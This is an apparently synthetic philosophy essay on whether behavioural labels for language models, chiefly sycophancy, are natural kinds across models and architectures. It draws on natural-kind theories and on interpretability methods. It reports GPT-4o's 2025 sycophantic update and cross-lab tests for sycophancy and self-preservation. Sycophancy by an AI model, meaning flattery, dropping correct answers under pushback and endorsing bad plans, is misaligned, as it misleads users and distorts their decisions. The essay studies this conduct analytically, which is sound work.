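# Whether Psychological Categories for Language Models Are Natural Kinds Across Architectures

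## What it means for a category to support predictions about new models

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised, so that what someone learns about some of its members is a guide to the rest. Gold is a standard example because a chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample knows it for all of them. Researchers classify the behaviour of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with terms from human psychology such as "sycophancy", "deception" and "self-preservation". It is an open question whether these terms pick out natural kinds or only group outputs that look alike to a human reader. The answer affects whether a finding about one model can be used to predict the behaviour of another.

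In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had combined with other changes to weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

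An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, might read this account and ask whether she should expect Claude to flatter people if it is trained on similar ratings. She might also ask whether a model that praises bad business plans is likely to give up correct answers when a user objects, and whether a remedy that OpenAI finds is worth trying on Claude. Her answers depend on whether sycophancy in GPT-4o and sycophancy in Claude are the same sort of thing. The companies already use the same terms for both. In August 2025 they published tests of each other's models, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists sycophancy and self-preservation among the things that Anthropic looked for in OpenAI's. Using the same word makes the results easy to compare, but it may refer to different things in the two companies' models.

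### Grue, jade and round green things

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that whether past cases support a prediction depends on the words used to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the problem by noting that one piece of copper conducting electricity is some evidence that all copper does, while one man in a room being a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same logical form, so form cannot explain why the observation supports the generalisation only in the copper case.

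Goodman then invented the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future moment *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so each is evidence for both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

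Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" for mentioning a time, because which predicates mention a time depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. Goodman imagined a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where a bleen thing is blue if someone examines it before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker of that language has to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so her definition of "green" mentions a time. Neither the grammar nor the meaning of the words shows which predicate is suited to prediction.

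Goodman calls a predicate projectible if it supports predictions about new cases, and he explains projectibility by past use. People have used "green" in far more predictions than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two competing hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman favors the one whose predicate is better entrenched. A word can also inherit entrenchment from a parent word. This explanation is awkward for labels on language models, because people have used "sycophantic" for centuries to make predictions about courtiers and employees, but for only a few years to make predictions about software. Letting the new use inherit entrenchment from the old one assumes that what holds of flatterers also holds of chatbots, which is part of what is in doubt.

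Other philosophers look for the difference in the world. W. V. Quine held that induction depends on similarity between instances, and that two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one that both count as grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists support for inductive inference among the criteria philosophers commonly propose for a natural kind, along with shared natural properties, a place in laws of nature and, more contentiously, sharp boundaries. One way to explain the similarity is Richard Boyd's account, in which some mechanism keeps a cluster of properties together. Projectibility alone may be too weak a condition. "Positively charged objects repel one another" supports predictions very well, but a uranium nucleus and a wool jumper rubbed with a balloon hardly belong to one natural kind.

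"Jade" is a familiar, well-entrenched word, but it can fail to support predictions because it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. A dealer who has handled thousands of pieces of jade, all of them green, might conclude that jade is green. If a laboratory then finds that every piece is jadeite, the dealer has excellent evidence about the color of jadeite but none about nephrite, even though every piece really was jade.

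If the dealer's inference were sound, anyone could get evidence about an unstudied group by joining it to a well-studied one under a new name. They could group copper and cheese as "copper-or-cheese", count copper wires as evidence that all copper-or-cheese conducts electricity, and deduce that cheese does. A category can still support predictions if it divides into two groups. We can safely predict the colour of other emeralds from African ones because all emeralds are alike in the respects that fix their colour. Jadeite and nephrite, however, differ in the structure on which a mineral's other properties depend. Sycophancy in language models may resemble jade. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) describes three modes of sycophancy that look much the same in a model's output but separate cleanly inside the model.

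A gerrymandered category supports even fewer predictions than jade, because its members share a description but little else that supports inference. The entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Mineralogists can keep most of what people believed about jade by splitting it into two kinds, but there are no such beliefs about round green things to keep. For language models, "outputs that would embarrass the developer" is a similar category. It includes flattery, an invented court case, a leaked password and an obscene joke, and finding that a model leaks passwords gives little reason to expect it to tell obscene jokes.

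Researchers could still measure such a category. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, automatically generates scenarios, and scores how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. It reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. A researcher could also enter a description of embarrassing outputs and get a score for each model, so getting a score is not evidence that the description picks out a kind.

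### Kinds without minds, and minds without kinds

The question about a label can now take a more exact form. Let *A* be the behaviour that earns a model the label, and *B* some further property, such as another behaviour or a response to a certain kind of training. Let *E* be the record of earlier models in which *A* and *B* went together. Someone observes *A* in a new model and wants to know about *B*. For the label to help, two inequalities should hold of the new model:

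Pr(*B* | *A*, *E*) > Pr(*B* | *A*)

Pr(*B* | *A*, *E*) > Pr(*B* | *E*)

The first inequality requires the record on earlier models to be informative about the new one. It fails when the label covers two different kinds, as "jade" covers jadeite and nephrite, and the earlier models belong to one kind and the new model to the other. The second requires the label to add something to the record. If every chatbot on the market gives up correct answers under pressure, a forecaster can predict the same of the next chatbot without checking whether it flatters anyone, so the label "sycophancy" doesn't improve the prediction. Both conditions can hold to different degrees, and both depend on the choice of *B* and the range of models. A label might support inferences about behaviour but not about remedies, or from one Llama model to the next but not to models outside that family.

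A psychological label can support predictions about new models even if it is unsettled whether models have minds or whether the label is true of them. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the disputes over whether words such as "reasoning", "understanding" and "belief" are true of these systems, and warn that people who use the words in different senses risk talking past one another. "Hurricane" is an excellent category for prediction, though hurricanes have no intentions. Similarly, suppose flattery, false praise and surrender under pressure rose and fell together in every model, and all responded to the same change in training. "Sycophancy" would then be a useful kind even if no model had ever wanted anyone's approval.

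A category can also fail to be a natural kind even when the mental states it covers are real. People remember things, but some philosophers argue that "memory" is too broad to be a natural kind, and that episodic memory (of events) and semantic memory (of facts) may each be one. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes and effects, regardless of what physically fills that role. Millikan (2021) argues in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological words name such roles, and very different mechanisms can fill them, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are necessarily different sciences. If so, two models could both deceive in the full sense of the word, and a researcher would still have no justification for applying a finding about deception in one to the other.

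How far this worry applies depends on how different the systems are. Neuroscientists generalise from a few dozen volunteers to people at large because human brains resemble one another in the relevant ways. Models from two developers might be as similar as two human brains, or they might work very differently. Only facts about how developers make the models and what goes on inside them can settle which.

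### How developers make models, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit a very large body of text, so that after "To be or not to" the model gives "be" a high probability. The result is a base model, which continues text well but answers questions unreliably. In the experiments for *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), base models given test questions often made up questions of their own, and the researchers had to filter out those outputs.

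Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The GPT-4o update used the thumbs-up ratings at this stage. Because a base model and its post-trained version share their pretraining, comparing the two can show what post-training changed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes such comparisons across 13 checkpoints, or saved versions of models. Pretraining and post-training make up a model's training regime.

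As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space associated with some behaviour or concept. For example, a researcher can average the activations over many flattering replies, subtract the average over many plain ones, and treat the difference as a candidate direction for flattery.

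A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether the reply in progress will endorse a user's mistake. Probes are commonly scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 scores a randomly chosen flattering reply above a randomly chosen plain one nine times in ten.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. In an example Millière and Buckner give, experimenters erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is strong evidence that the model had been using that information. Steering also tests for causal effects. The researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model is writing and observes its behaviour.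 If the flattery direction is correctly labelled, adding it should produce more praise, and subtracting it less.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If the directions for flattery and for giving in under pressure had a similarity of 0.9 in some model, they might well share a mechanism; a similarity of 0.05 would be evidence against that. The comparison works only within a single model, because different models have different internal coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. A cosine between a direction in Llama and a direction in Qwen is meaningless without a way to map one space onto the other.

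### Families and architectures

A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Anthropic's Claude, and its members usually share data and methods. An architecture is the computational design of the network, and the dominant one is the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, updates the numbers for each token with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

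Different model families often share an architecture. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how far the wording of a prompt affects sycophancy, covers nine models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The models come from four developers' families, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but all nine are transformers. Finding a pattern in all of them would not show whether it holds in a model of another design, such as Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Most of the models that researchers study are transformers, so findings described as holding "across architectures" have often been tested only across developers.

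Even across developers, agreement between model families can be weaker evidence than the number of families suggests. Developers pretrain on overlapping collections of web text and follow similar recipes afterwards, so four families may agree because they were trained in similar ways. Models from a single developer also vary considerably. The April update changed GPT-4o's behaviour, though the model stayed in the same family. In the 2025 cross-tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved more robustly than its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with misuse. For predicting a new model's behaviour, the family name is a rough substitute for knowing how the model was trained, which developers seldom disclose in full.

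### Five questions for any category

Anyone judging a category can ask five questions about it. Their order matters because, for example, testing whether behaviours vary together requires first deciding which behaviours the label covers.

1. What standard must the category meet? Some philosophers require a mechanism that holds the properties together and others only a stable cluster of them, and the choice decides which evidence counts.

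2. What definition fixes the label? *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites one study in which some models matched users' views in more than 90% of cases, and another in which models dropped their own answers for the user's 58.2% of the time. Both results go by the name of sycophancy, and they count different acts.

3. What covariation is there? If the behaviours under the label do not rise and fall together from model to model, a high score on one test of "sycophancy" predicts nothing about the next. The label then has the same defect as a notion of intelligence that means only "whatever the IQ test measures".

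4. What mechanism produces the behaviours? One cause, inside the models or in their training, might lie behind them all, or several unrelated causes might produce outputs that look alike.

5. What carries over? A finding may hold in the models where researchers made it and fail in another family, under another training regime, or in a network that is not a transformer.

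## Choosing a standard: property clusters and the rival accounts

Richard Boyd's account of kinds as homeostatic property clusters (HPC) is the most prominent alternative to the older view that every natural kind has an essence. Boyd had in mind categories such as biological species, whose members resemble one another although no single feature defines them. Behavioural labels for language models are similar, since researchers may call two models sycophantic because of partly different behaviours. The HPC account is therefore a reasonable first standard, but philosophers have proposed others, some of which would exclude categories that Boyd would accept.

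### Clusters and the mechanisms behind them

An HPC kind consists of a group of properties that often occur together, plus the mechanisms that cause this. The word "homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes such as sweating and shivering that return the body to its normal temperature. Because the mechanisms work imperfectly, a member can lack any one of the properties, or even a few, and still belong to the kind. There may also be borderline cases where no fact determines whether something belongs.

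In *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, Serpico and Guala (2025) describe two sorts of prediction that such a kind supports. If a system has properties *P*1 and *P*2, it probably has *P*3 as well. If *P*3 is missing, it will probably come back, unless something disturbs the system badly.

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, defends cluster kinds against the idea that people simply make up their classifications. John Locke held that things are alike and unlike by nature, but that the human mind sorts them into kinds. Boyd points out that this would leave chemists with no basis for generalising. Suppose every sample of a substance tested so far has dissolved in acid because of its microscopic structure. Chemists can expect the next sample to dissolve only if they have reason to think it has a similar structure, and an arbitrary definition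 of the substance gives them no such reason. Scientists therefore have to discover how to define a kind, and they revise the definition as they learn more about causes.

Ian Hacking objected that this may work for chemical substances but not for loose families of things, because people decide what belongs to a family. Boyd replied that when a category is important in prediction or explanation, the causal structure of the world determines which properties belong in its cluster. Which categories are important still depends on the discipline. Researchers predicting whether a model will mislead its users may need different categories than engineers deciding which training data to change.

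Tigers, for example, share a cluster of properties that includes orange fur with black stripes, a large body, four legs, retractable claws, a diet of meat and a pregnancy of about three and a half months. White tigers and three-legged tigers each lack one of these properties but are still tigers. In a passage that Slater (2014) quotes in *Natural Kindness*, Boyd lists several mechanisms that maintain a species, including interbreeding within it, reproductive isolation from other species, shared selection pressures and constraints on development. If a mutation makes a cub easier for prey to see, the cub will probably catch less and leave fewer descendants, so the usual colouring persists. Because of such mechanisms, a vet who has anaesthetised forty tigers can estimate the right dose for another.

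The properties in some clusters occur together much more reliably than those in others. The tube worm *Riftia pachyptila* has no digestive tract and depends on bacteria inside its body, which it supplies with hydrogen sulphide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the worm cannot lack any property that its bacteria need to survive, so those properties almost always occur together. In other species, some characteristic properties never occur in the same individual. Among peafowl, for example, only males have long trains and only females lay eggs. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* handles species with several forms by treating co-occurrence in terms of information. A long train is good evidence about the rest of a bird's anatomy, including the absence of eggs.

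### What sycophancy would have to be

To apply the account to sycophancy, a researcher must first decide what the members of the kind are. They could be single replies, whole models, or dispositions, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Dispositions are the most useful choice, because engineers want to know what a model will do in future conversations. Sorting dispositions into kinds is reasonable. Khalidi argues in *Cognitive Ontology* that cognitive scientists classify states, capacities and processes as well as individuals.

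A plausible cluster would include these properties:

- The model agrees with opinions that the user has stated.
- It gives up correct answers when the user objects.
- It praises poor work if the user seems attached to it.
- It endorses plans that an impartial adviser would question.
- It does all of this less when it has no clue to what the user wants to hear.

The last property distinguishes sycophancy from indiscriminate praise and ignorance. A model might lack one of the five properties and still be sycophantic, just as a white tiger is still a tiger.

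The obvious candidate mechanism is training on human approval. If the people who rate replies prefer those that agree with them, training will strengthen whatever in the network produces agreement. While training continues, the process is homeostatic in a fairly literal sense, since any reply that contradicts the user makes further contradiction less likely. Once training ends, the behaviours stay together only because nothing disturbs them, and if later training removed one, nothing would bring it back. Another candidate is a mechanism inside the finished model, such as a representation of what the user hopes to hear that influences the model's answers in all of these situations.

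If sycophancy is an HPC kind, someone who sees a new model praise poor work and echo opinions should be able to predict that it will also abandon correct answers. A change in the ratings that reduces false praise should reduce the other behaviours too. A comparison with disease suggests further inferences to test. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, treats the bodily process underlying a disease as the mechanism, and its symptoms, biological signature, response to treatment and prognosis as the cluster. The behaviours listed above are like symptoms. A direction in the model's activations might be like a biological signature, the effect of retraining like the response to treatment, and the course of the behaviour over later training like a prognosis. If the label "sycophancy" only grouped symptoms, it would be more like the name of a symptom, such as "fever", than the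 name of a disease, such as "malaria".

### Essences

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam set a stricter standard, on which the members of a natural kind share an underlying nature that makes them what they are. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, so a metal that looked just like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold. Kripke argues similarly that if we found animals that looked like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, we would deny that they were tigers. The underlying nature also explains why the visible properties occur together.

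An essentialist would not accept sycophancy as a natural kind until someone had found an internal property that all sycophantic models, and no others, share. If that property were found, perhaps a particular circuit, some models that flatter their users might turn out not to be sycophantic, just as reptiles that looked like tigers would not be tigers. Some essentialists, including Brian Ellis, also require sharp boundaries between kinds. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom falls between them. The rate at which models give in to users has no such gaps, so sycophancy would probably fail this condition even if a single mechanism produced all of it.

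But species have trouble meeting the essentialist standard too. Slater remarks that they seem to have no intrinsic properties that could serve as essences, and Serpico and Guala report that philosophers of science have largely abandoned essentialism. Nathan Salmon also showed that the well-known argument from the word "water" to the essence of water depends on a further essentialist premise, that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. If tigers fail the essentialist standard and zoologists can still make predictions about them, then the failure of "sycophancy" to meet it is weak evidence against that category's usefulness.

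### Stability without a mechanism

Slater thinks Boyd's standard is also too strict in one way, because it requires a mechanism. A mechanism helps with prediction only by keeping a cluster stable, and Slater argues that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for stability. The thermostat in his guest room is a perfect example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep the temperature stable if the wiring is unreliable. To show that a mechanism is not necessary, he cites two species of the fruit fly genus *Drosophila* that are almost indistinguishable but do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot explain why they are alike. They are alike partly because they inherited their features from common ancestors and little has happened since to change them. The frozen weights of a language model are similarly stable because nothing changes them.

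Slater therefore defines a kind by the stability itself. Let [φ] be a cluster of properties, and let [φ1], [φ2] and so on be sub-clusters, each containing some of the properties but not all. The cluster has what Slater calls cliquish stability if, for many of its sub-clusters and for anything *x*,

*p* □→ (([φ1]*x* ⇒ [φ]*x*) ∧ ([φ2]*x* ⇒ [φ]*x*) ∧ …)

The arrow ⇒ means "makes it probable that", and *p* □→ means "if *p* were the case, it would be the case that". Anything that has some of the properties therefore probably has the whole cluster, and this would still be so if circumstances changed as *p* describes. This should also hold under several such changes at once. Slater compares the properties to a clique of friends. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too, however long they all stay.

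This definition allows an individual to lose the properties in the cluster. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, ChatGPT flattered people less. That would be evidence against a stable cluster of sycophantic behaviours if ChatGPT went on abandoning correct answers just as often, but not if the other behaviours declined too.

The cluster doesn't have to survive every imaginable change. Slater borrows Marc Lange's example of anthropologists' belief that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. If true, this is a historical accident that a slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have prevented. An emergency room doctor can still rely on it, because nothing she might do differently for a patient would change it. Similarly, someone testing sycophancy needs to know whether the behaviours would still occur together if developers changed the prompts,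 the training data or the random starting weights, but not whether they would if human history had been different.

Slater would thus accept sycophancy as a kind on behavioural evidence alone, if there were enough of it, but it is hard to know when there is enough. Slater discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a roulette wheel on which the ball lands on red fifty times in a row. If we know that the wheel is fair, we have no reason to bet on red next time, because the run was a fluke. Slater can reply that the run was not stable, since a slightly different spin would have ended it. But researchers cannot observe such stability directly. They have a record of models in which the behaviours occurred together, and to judge whether this would continue under an untried training method, they need some idea of why it has happened so far. Slater grants that finding a mechanism may be an important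 part of determining whether a cluster is stable, but denies that the definition of a kind should mention one.

### Causal networks, copying and trajectories

Khalidi takes a position between Boyd and Slater. He requires the properties of a kind to be causally linked, but does not require a mechanism that holds them in equilibrium. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties or sets of properties with systematic causal connections to others. These properties may concern a thing's function or its relations to other things. This suits sycophancy, because whether a reply is sycophantic depends on what the user wants to hear.

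Khalidi would probably accept sycophancy as a kind if training on approval produced one disposition, and that disposition caused the model to give false praise, give in under pressure and endorse bad plans. If each behaviour had its own cause and they shared no important effects, the causal diagram would contain several nodes, and "sycophancy" would not name any of them.

Ruth Millikan uses history to explain why members of many kinds resemble each other. Dogs are alike because they descend from other dogs, and copies of a book are alike because printers worked from the same text. Paul Griffiths concludes that a property found in one organism is more likely to turn up in related organisms than in unrelated ones. Things can also be grouped by function. Millikan's *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014) classes hearts and beliefs that it is raining as function categories,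 but dogs and people as natural kinds.

If "sycophancy" means behaviour whose function is to win approval, Millikan would probably deny that it is a natural kind. But models that inherit their weights from the same base model might form one. A habit of flattery that many models picked up from the same human writing might also qualify, because copying would explain why it is similar in all of them.

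Serpico and Guala focus more on where a system is heading than on its ancestry. They borrow the biologist Conrad Waddington's image of a developing system as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Once the ball has entered a valley, small pushes do not get it out. A new kind begins at a fork, and its members are the systems that have taken the same path, even if their present properties differ. For example, a cell that has just started to become cancerous is on the same path as a tumour cell, though it may still look more like a healthy one.

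Two checkpoints of a model could be misleading in the same way if they gave in to users equally often, but one came from a training run that was strengthening the habit and the other from a run that was removing it. Sycophancy would be a kind in Serpico and Guala's sense if training had real forks, so that models past a certain point reliably became more sycophantic and resisted modest attempts at correction. If sycophancy rose and fell smoothly with the share of flattering examples in the data, no fork would mark its boundary. It might still be an ordinary property cluster, since Serpico and Guala offer their account as a complement to Boyd's. Developers can also restore an earlier checkpoint, which cells cannot do, but this replaces the model with an older one and is no evidence that more training would have reversed the change.

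Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon begin with the classifications that successful sciences use. They object that the HPC account leaves out some of these and lets in categories that scientists have rejected. They propose judging a whole classificatory programme, which includes the rules for sorting things and the aims the sorting is meant to serve. The rules should fit the aims, and the programme should be empirically testable and make progress. According to Serpico and Guala, on Reydon and Ereshefsky's later view, kinds are representations grounded in reality but designed for various goals, some of them unrelated to knowledge.

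Whether sycophancy counts as a natural kind would then depend on how research on it develops. Ereshefsky and Reydon could count it as progress if researchers started from models that echo users' political opinions, used the category to predict false praise, and then found a training method that reduced both. They would have much less reason to accept the category if researchers kept adding sycophancy tests whose results didn't help predict one another.

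### When two mechanisms count as the same

The most serious objection to the HPC account concerns its mechanisms. Boyd wants the world, not our conventions, to determine what kinds there are. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention still plays a part when we decide which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. Scientists may lump two categories together or split one, depending on which mechanism they consult.

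This could happen with sycophancy. Described coarsely, the mechanism is "training that rewards agreement", and GPT-4o and Claude might well share it. A finer description would separate users' thumbs-up ratings from paid raters' comparisons, and the two models might then differ. At the level of individual weights, even two runs of the same training recipe from different random starting points would produce different mechanisms. Researchers could also disagree about whether the mechanism includes the human raters and the reward signal or only the network they helped to shape. Depending on these choices, a researcher could count sycophancy as one kind, several kinds or one kind per model, all from the same facts.

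Craver adds a regress problem, which Slater illustrates with liver cells. The liver cells in Slater's body and those in his wife's are presumably the same kind of cell, but separate mechanisms maintain them. To count the cells as one kind, we have to count these mechanisms as one kind. If we do so because the same kind of further mechanism explains them, we have to ask what makes those further mechanisms one kind. If we do so because they have the same kinds of parts, we need an account of what makes the parts the same kind.

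One reply is that Craver's examples of lumping and splitting assume too simple a rule, that each kind has exactly one mechanism. Boyd's list for biological species contains at least half a dozen mechanisms working together. If a kind can have several mechanisms, finding two behind sycophancy would not automatically mean that there are two kinds of sycophancy. This reply does not help researchers decide whether two models share the same mechanisms.

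Khalidi replies more generally that our interests select which causal structures we study but do not normally shape them. In *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) reproduces diagrams showing that American and British butchers divide a cow quite differently. A sceptic about natural kinds might say that scientists' categories are no better founded than cuts of beef. Khalidi answers that an interest in finding real groupings can lead people to them, so showing that a category serves some interest does not show that it is conventional. John Dupré goes further and holds that there are countless legitimate ways to classify the same things, all reflecting real differences.

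Slater concedes more, accepting that a cluster may be a kind for one field and not for another, because fields differ in how reliable they need a cluster to be and which changes it has to survive. But after a field has set these requirements, its researchers can still be wrong about whether the properties occur together. For example, a researcher can define sycophancy to include giving in under pressure, but that definition does not determine whether models that flatter will also give in.

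I think, on balance, that Craver is right about the role of interests and that this does less damage than it first appears to.

For a given purpose, there is usually a right level of description. An engineer who plans to change how raters score replies needs to know whether two models have similar reward signals, but not about their circuits. A researcher who plans to subtract a direction from a model's activations does need to know about the circuits. Researchers have to fix the level before they see the results. Otherwise they can count two mechanisms as one when the models behave alike and as two when they don't, and no finding could count against the category.

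### Whether artefacts can form natural kinds

Language models are artefacts, but on Khalidi's view artefacts can belong to natural kinds. He thinks the word "natural" is misleading because its proper contrast is with "arbitrary", and he includes artificially intelligent systems among the human products that are no less real or objective than things found in nature. Chemical kinds can also include manufactured samples, since vitamin C from a factory is the same substance as vitamin C from an orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes rutherfordium, a synthetic element, as a good candidate for a natural kind. It treats bismuth germanate, an entirely synthetic compound that physicists use in particle detectors, as a less certain case.

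Hacking raises a harder problem about categories that apply to people. When psychiatrists or officials classify people, those people may come to see themselves differently and change their behaviour, so the category alters the people it describes. Something similar can happen with language models. Once developers have a test for sycophancy, they can train against it, and the behaviours it measures may become rarer while related behaviours stay the same. Articles about sycophantic chatbots can also end up in later models' training data.

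Sycophancy depends on people in the way that a bank run does. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run, but the run is then a real event with real effects, whereas a convention exists only because people accept it. Developers cause sycophancy and can change it, but a model that drops correct answers when users object does so whatever anyone calls it. Hacking's feedback therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy from being a kind, though it may make the kind short-lived. Properties that occurred together in the models of 2024 could stop doing so once developers began to train against some of them.

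### One kind with several mechanisms

The same behaviour may also have different causes in different models. Philosophers call this multiple realisability when it applies to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the usual example, pain, which many philosophers think very different physical states could realise.

A multiply realised category can support some predictions but not others. The wings of birds, bats and aeroplanes are built very differently, but what an engineer knows about lift in one is useful for the others because the same laws of aerodynamics apply to all of them. A discovery about how feathers grow is useful only for birds.

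Suppose one model gives up correct answers because it has learned to infer what users believe and agree with it, while another does so because it treats every objection as evidence of a mistake. Both will fail a test in which users push back, and both will be poor tutors for a student who is confidently wrong. But if a user states a false opinion and never objects, only the first model is likely to agree. Training a model to give less weight to unsupported objections might fix the second model but barely change the first. As with jade, using one word for both would obscure a difference that matters for some predictions.

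Philosophers would disagree about whether this case involves a single kind. Millikan would expect separate generalisations for each kind of system, while Slater would accept a single kind if the cluster were stable enough across both models. On Boyd's account, the answer depends on whether something outside the models explains the resemblance, since the mechanisms that maintain a species include its environment as well as its genes. If both developers rewarded agreement, that could have produced the same cluster of behaviours through different circuits. Sycophancy could then be an HPC kind whose mechanism lies in training, and researchers could reasonably transfer findings about reward signals, but not about circuits, from one model to the other.

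Someone judging a label can therefore choose the standard to suit the inference. To predict how often a new model will give in to users, she needs only Slater's stable cluster, provided the model resembles those researchers have already tested. To predict the effect of a new remedy or an untried training regime, she needs Boyd's fuller standard, because she has to know what makes the behaviours go together and whether the change would affect it. If the remedy works on a model's internal activations, she needs evidence that the two models have similar internal mechanisms, not just a shared cause in training.

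## Four possible verdicts, from disputes over emotions and concepts

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the categories of human psychology are natural kinds. Two of the best-developed disputes concern "emotion" and "concept". In each, a critic has proposed that scientific psychology stop using the word, a position called eliminativism. The replies show that someone who doubts a category has options besides dropping it.

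### Emotion

In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths argues that different emotions will have to be explained by different theories. Suppose a man standing in line outside a nightclub is poked sharply in the back. He spins round with a threatening expression, his body ready for a fight, before he knows who did it. His anger is an affect program, a brief and highly automatic response that starts before the brain has finished processing what happened. This response occurs in all human cultures and depends on old parts of the brain that we share with many other vertebrates. Now suppose a woman feels guilty while negotiating with her husband and their lawyers, and over a long session her guilt affects which demands she concedes. Her emotion lasts longer than the man's, requires a sophisticated understanding of her situation and helps to control her plans.

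Griffiths therefore compares "emotion" with "jade". He thinks psychologists should study affect programs and complex emotions separately, as mineralogists study jadeite and nephrite. He doesn't deny that "emotion" can be defined. "Superlunary" is easy to define as "beyond the orbit of the moon", but astronomers since Galileo have agreed that superlunary objects are not a natural kind.

Griffiths also draws on evolutionary biology. Biologists call a similarity between two species a homology if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and an analogy if natural selection fitted unrelated structures to the same task. Homologous traits usually have similar mechanisms, even when they look different. A chimpanzee's threat display doesn't look much like human anger, but the muscles involved and the order in which they move show that the two are homologous. Fear in rats and fear in octopuses are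 only analogous, so a discovery about how a rat's brain detects danger is a poor guide to how an octopus's does. Griffiths thinks that everyday emotion words often group states by the situations they deal with, like danger. Such groups may be useful in ecology, but they are less useful to psychologists, who are looking for mechanisms.

Several writers have tried to show that emotions form a single category. Antonio Damasio's research suggests that complex emotions are elaborations of basic ones, and Jesse Prinz compares basic emotions to hard liquor and complex emotions to cocktails. Griffiths finds this promising, but points out that basic emotions also occur on their own, as in phobias, and can conflict with a person's considered judgement. Martha Nussbaum holds that all emotions are intelligent responses to the perception of value. Griffiths replies that different parts of the brain can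 evaluate the same thing differently. People who know the cockroach in their drink is sterile still feel disgusted, because the process behind the disgust has no access to that knowledge.

Griffiths accepts that particular affect programs may be natural kinds. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?*, doubts even this. She reasons that if anger were a natural kind, one cause would produce a scowl, a rise in blood pressure and an urge to hit, so these should tend to occur together. Psychologists usually take strong correlations among measures as a sign of a common cause and weak ones as a sign of separate causes. The studies Barrett reviews report correlations that are modest, absent or even negative.

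The closest matches are between people's faces and their reports of what they feel. One study found effect sizes from .34 to .52 for anger and sadness, and another found .73 and .74 for amusement and sadness. When researchers looked only at a state's pleasantness and intensity, they found closer matches, from .76 to .90. Barrett suggests that some of the apparent evidence for particular emotions may be evidence about pleasantness or arousal.

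Brain imaging results were no clearer. Two reviews of largely the same studies looked for areas that became more active during each emotion. One found that 60% of fear studies reported more activity in the amygdala, while the other found that fewer than 40% did. For anger, one review found no consistent location, while the other found a consistent location in more than 80% of studies. These results don't settle the question. Khalidi (2023) argues in *Cognitive Kinds* that a psychological category can be valid without coinciding with any structure in the brain.

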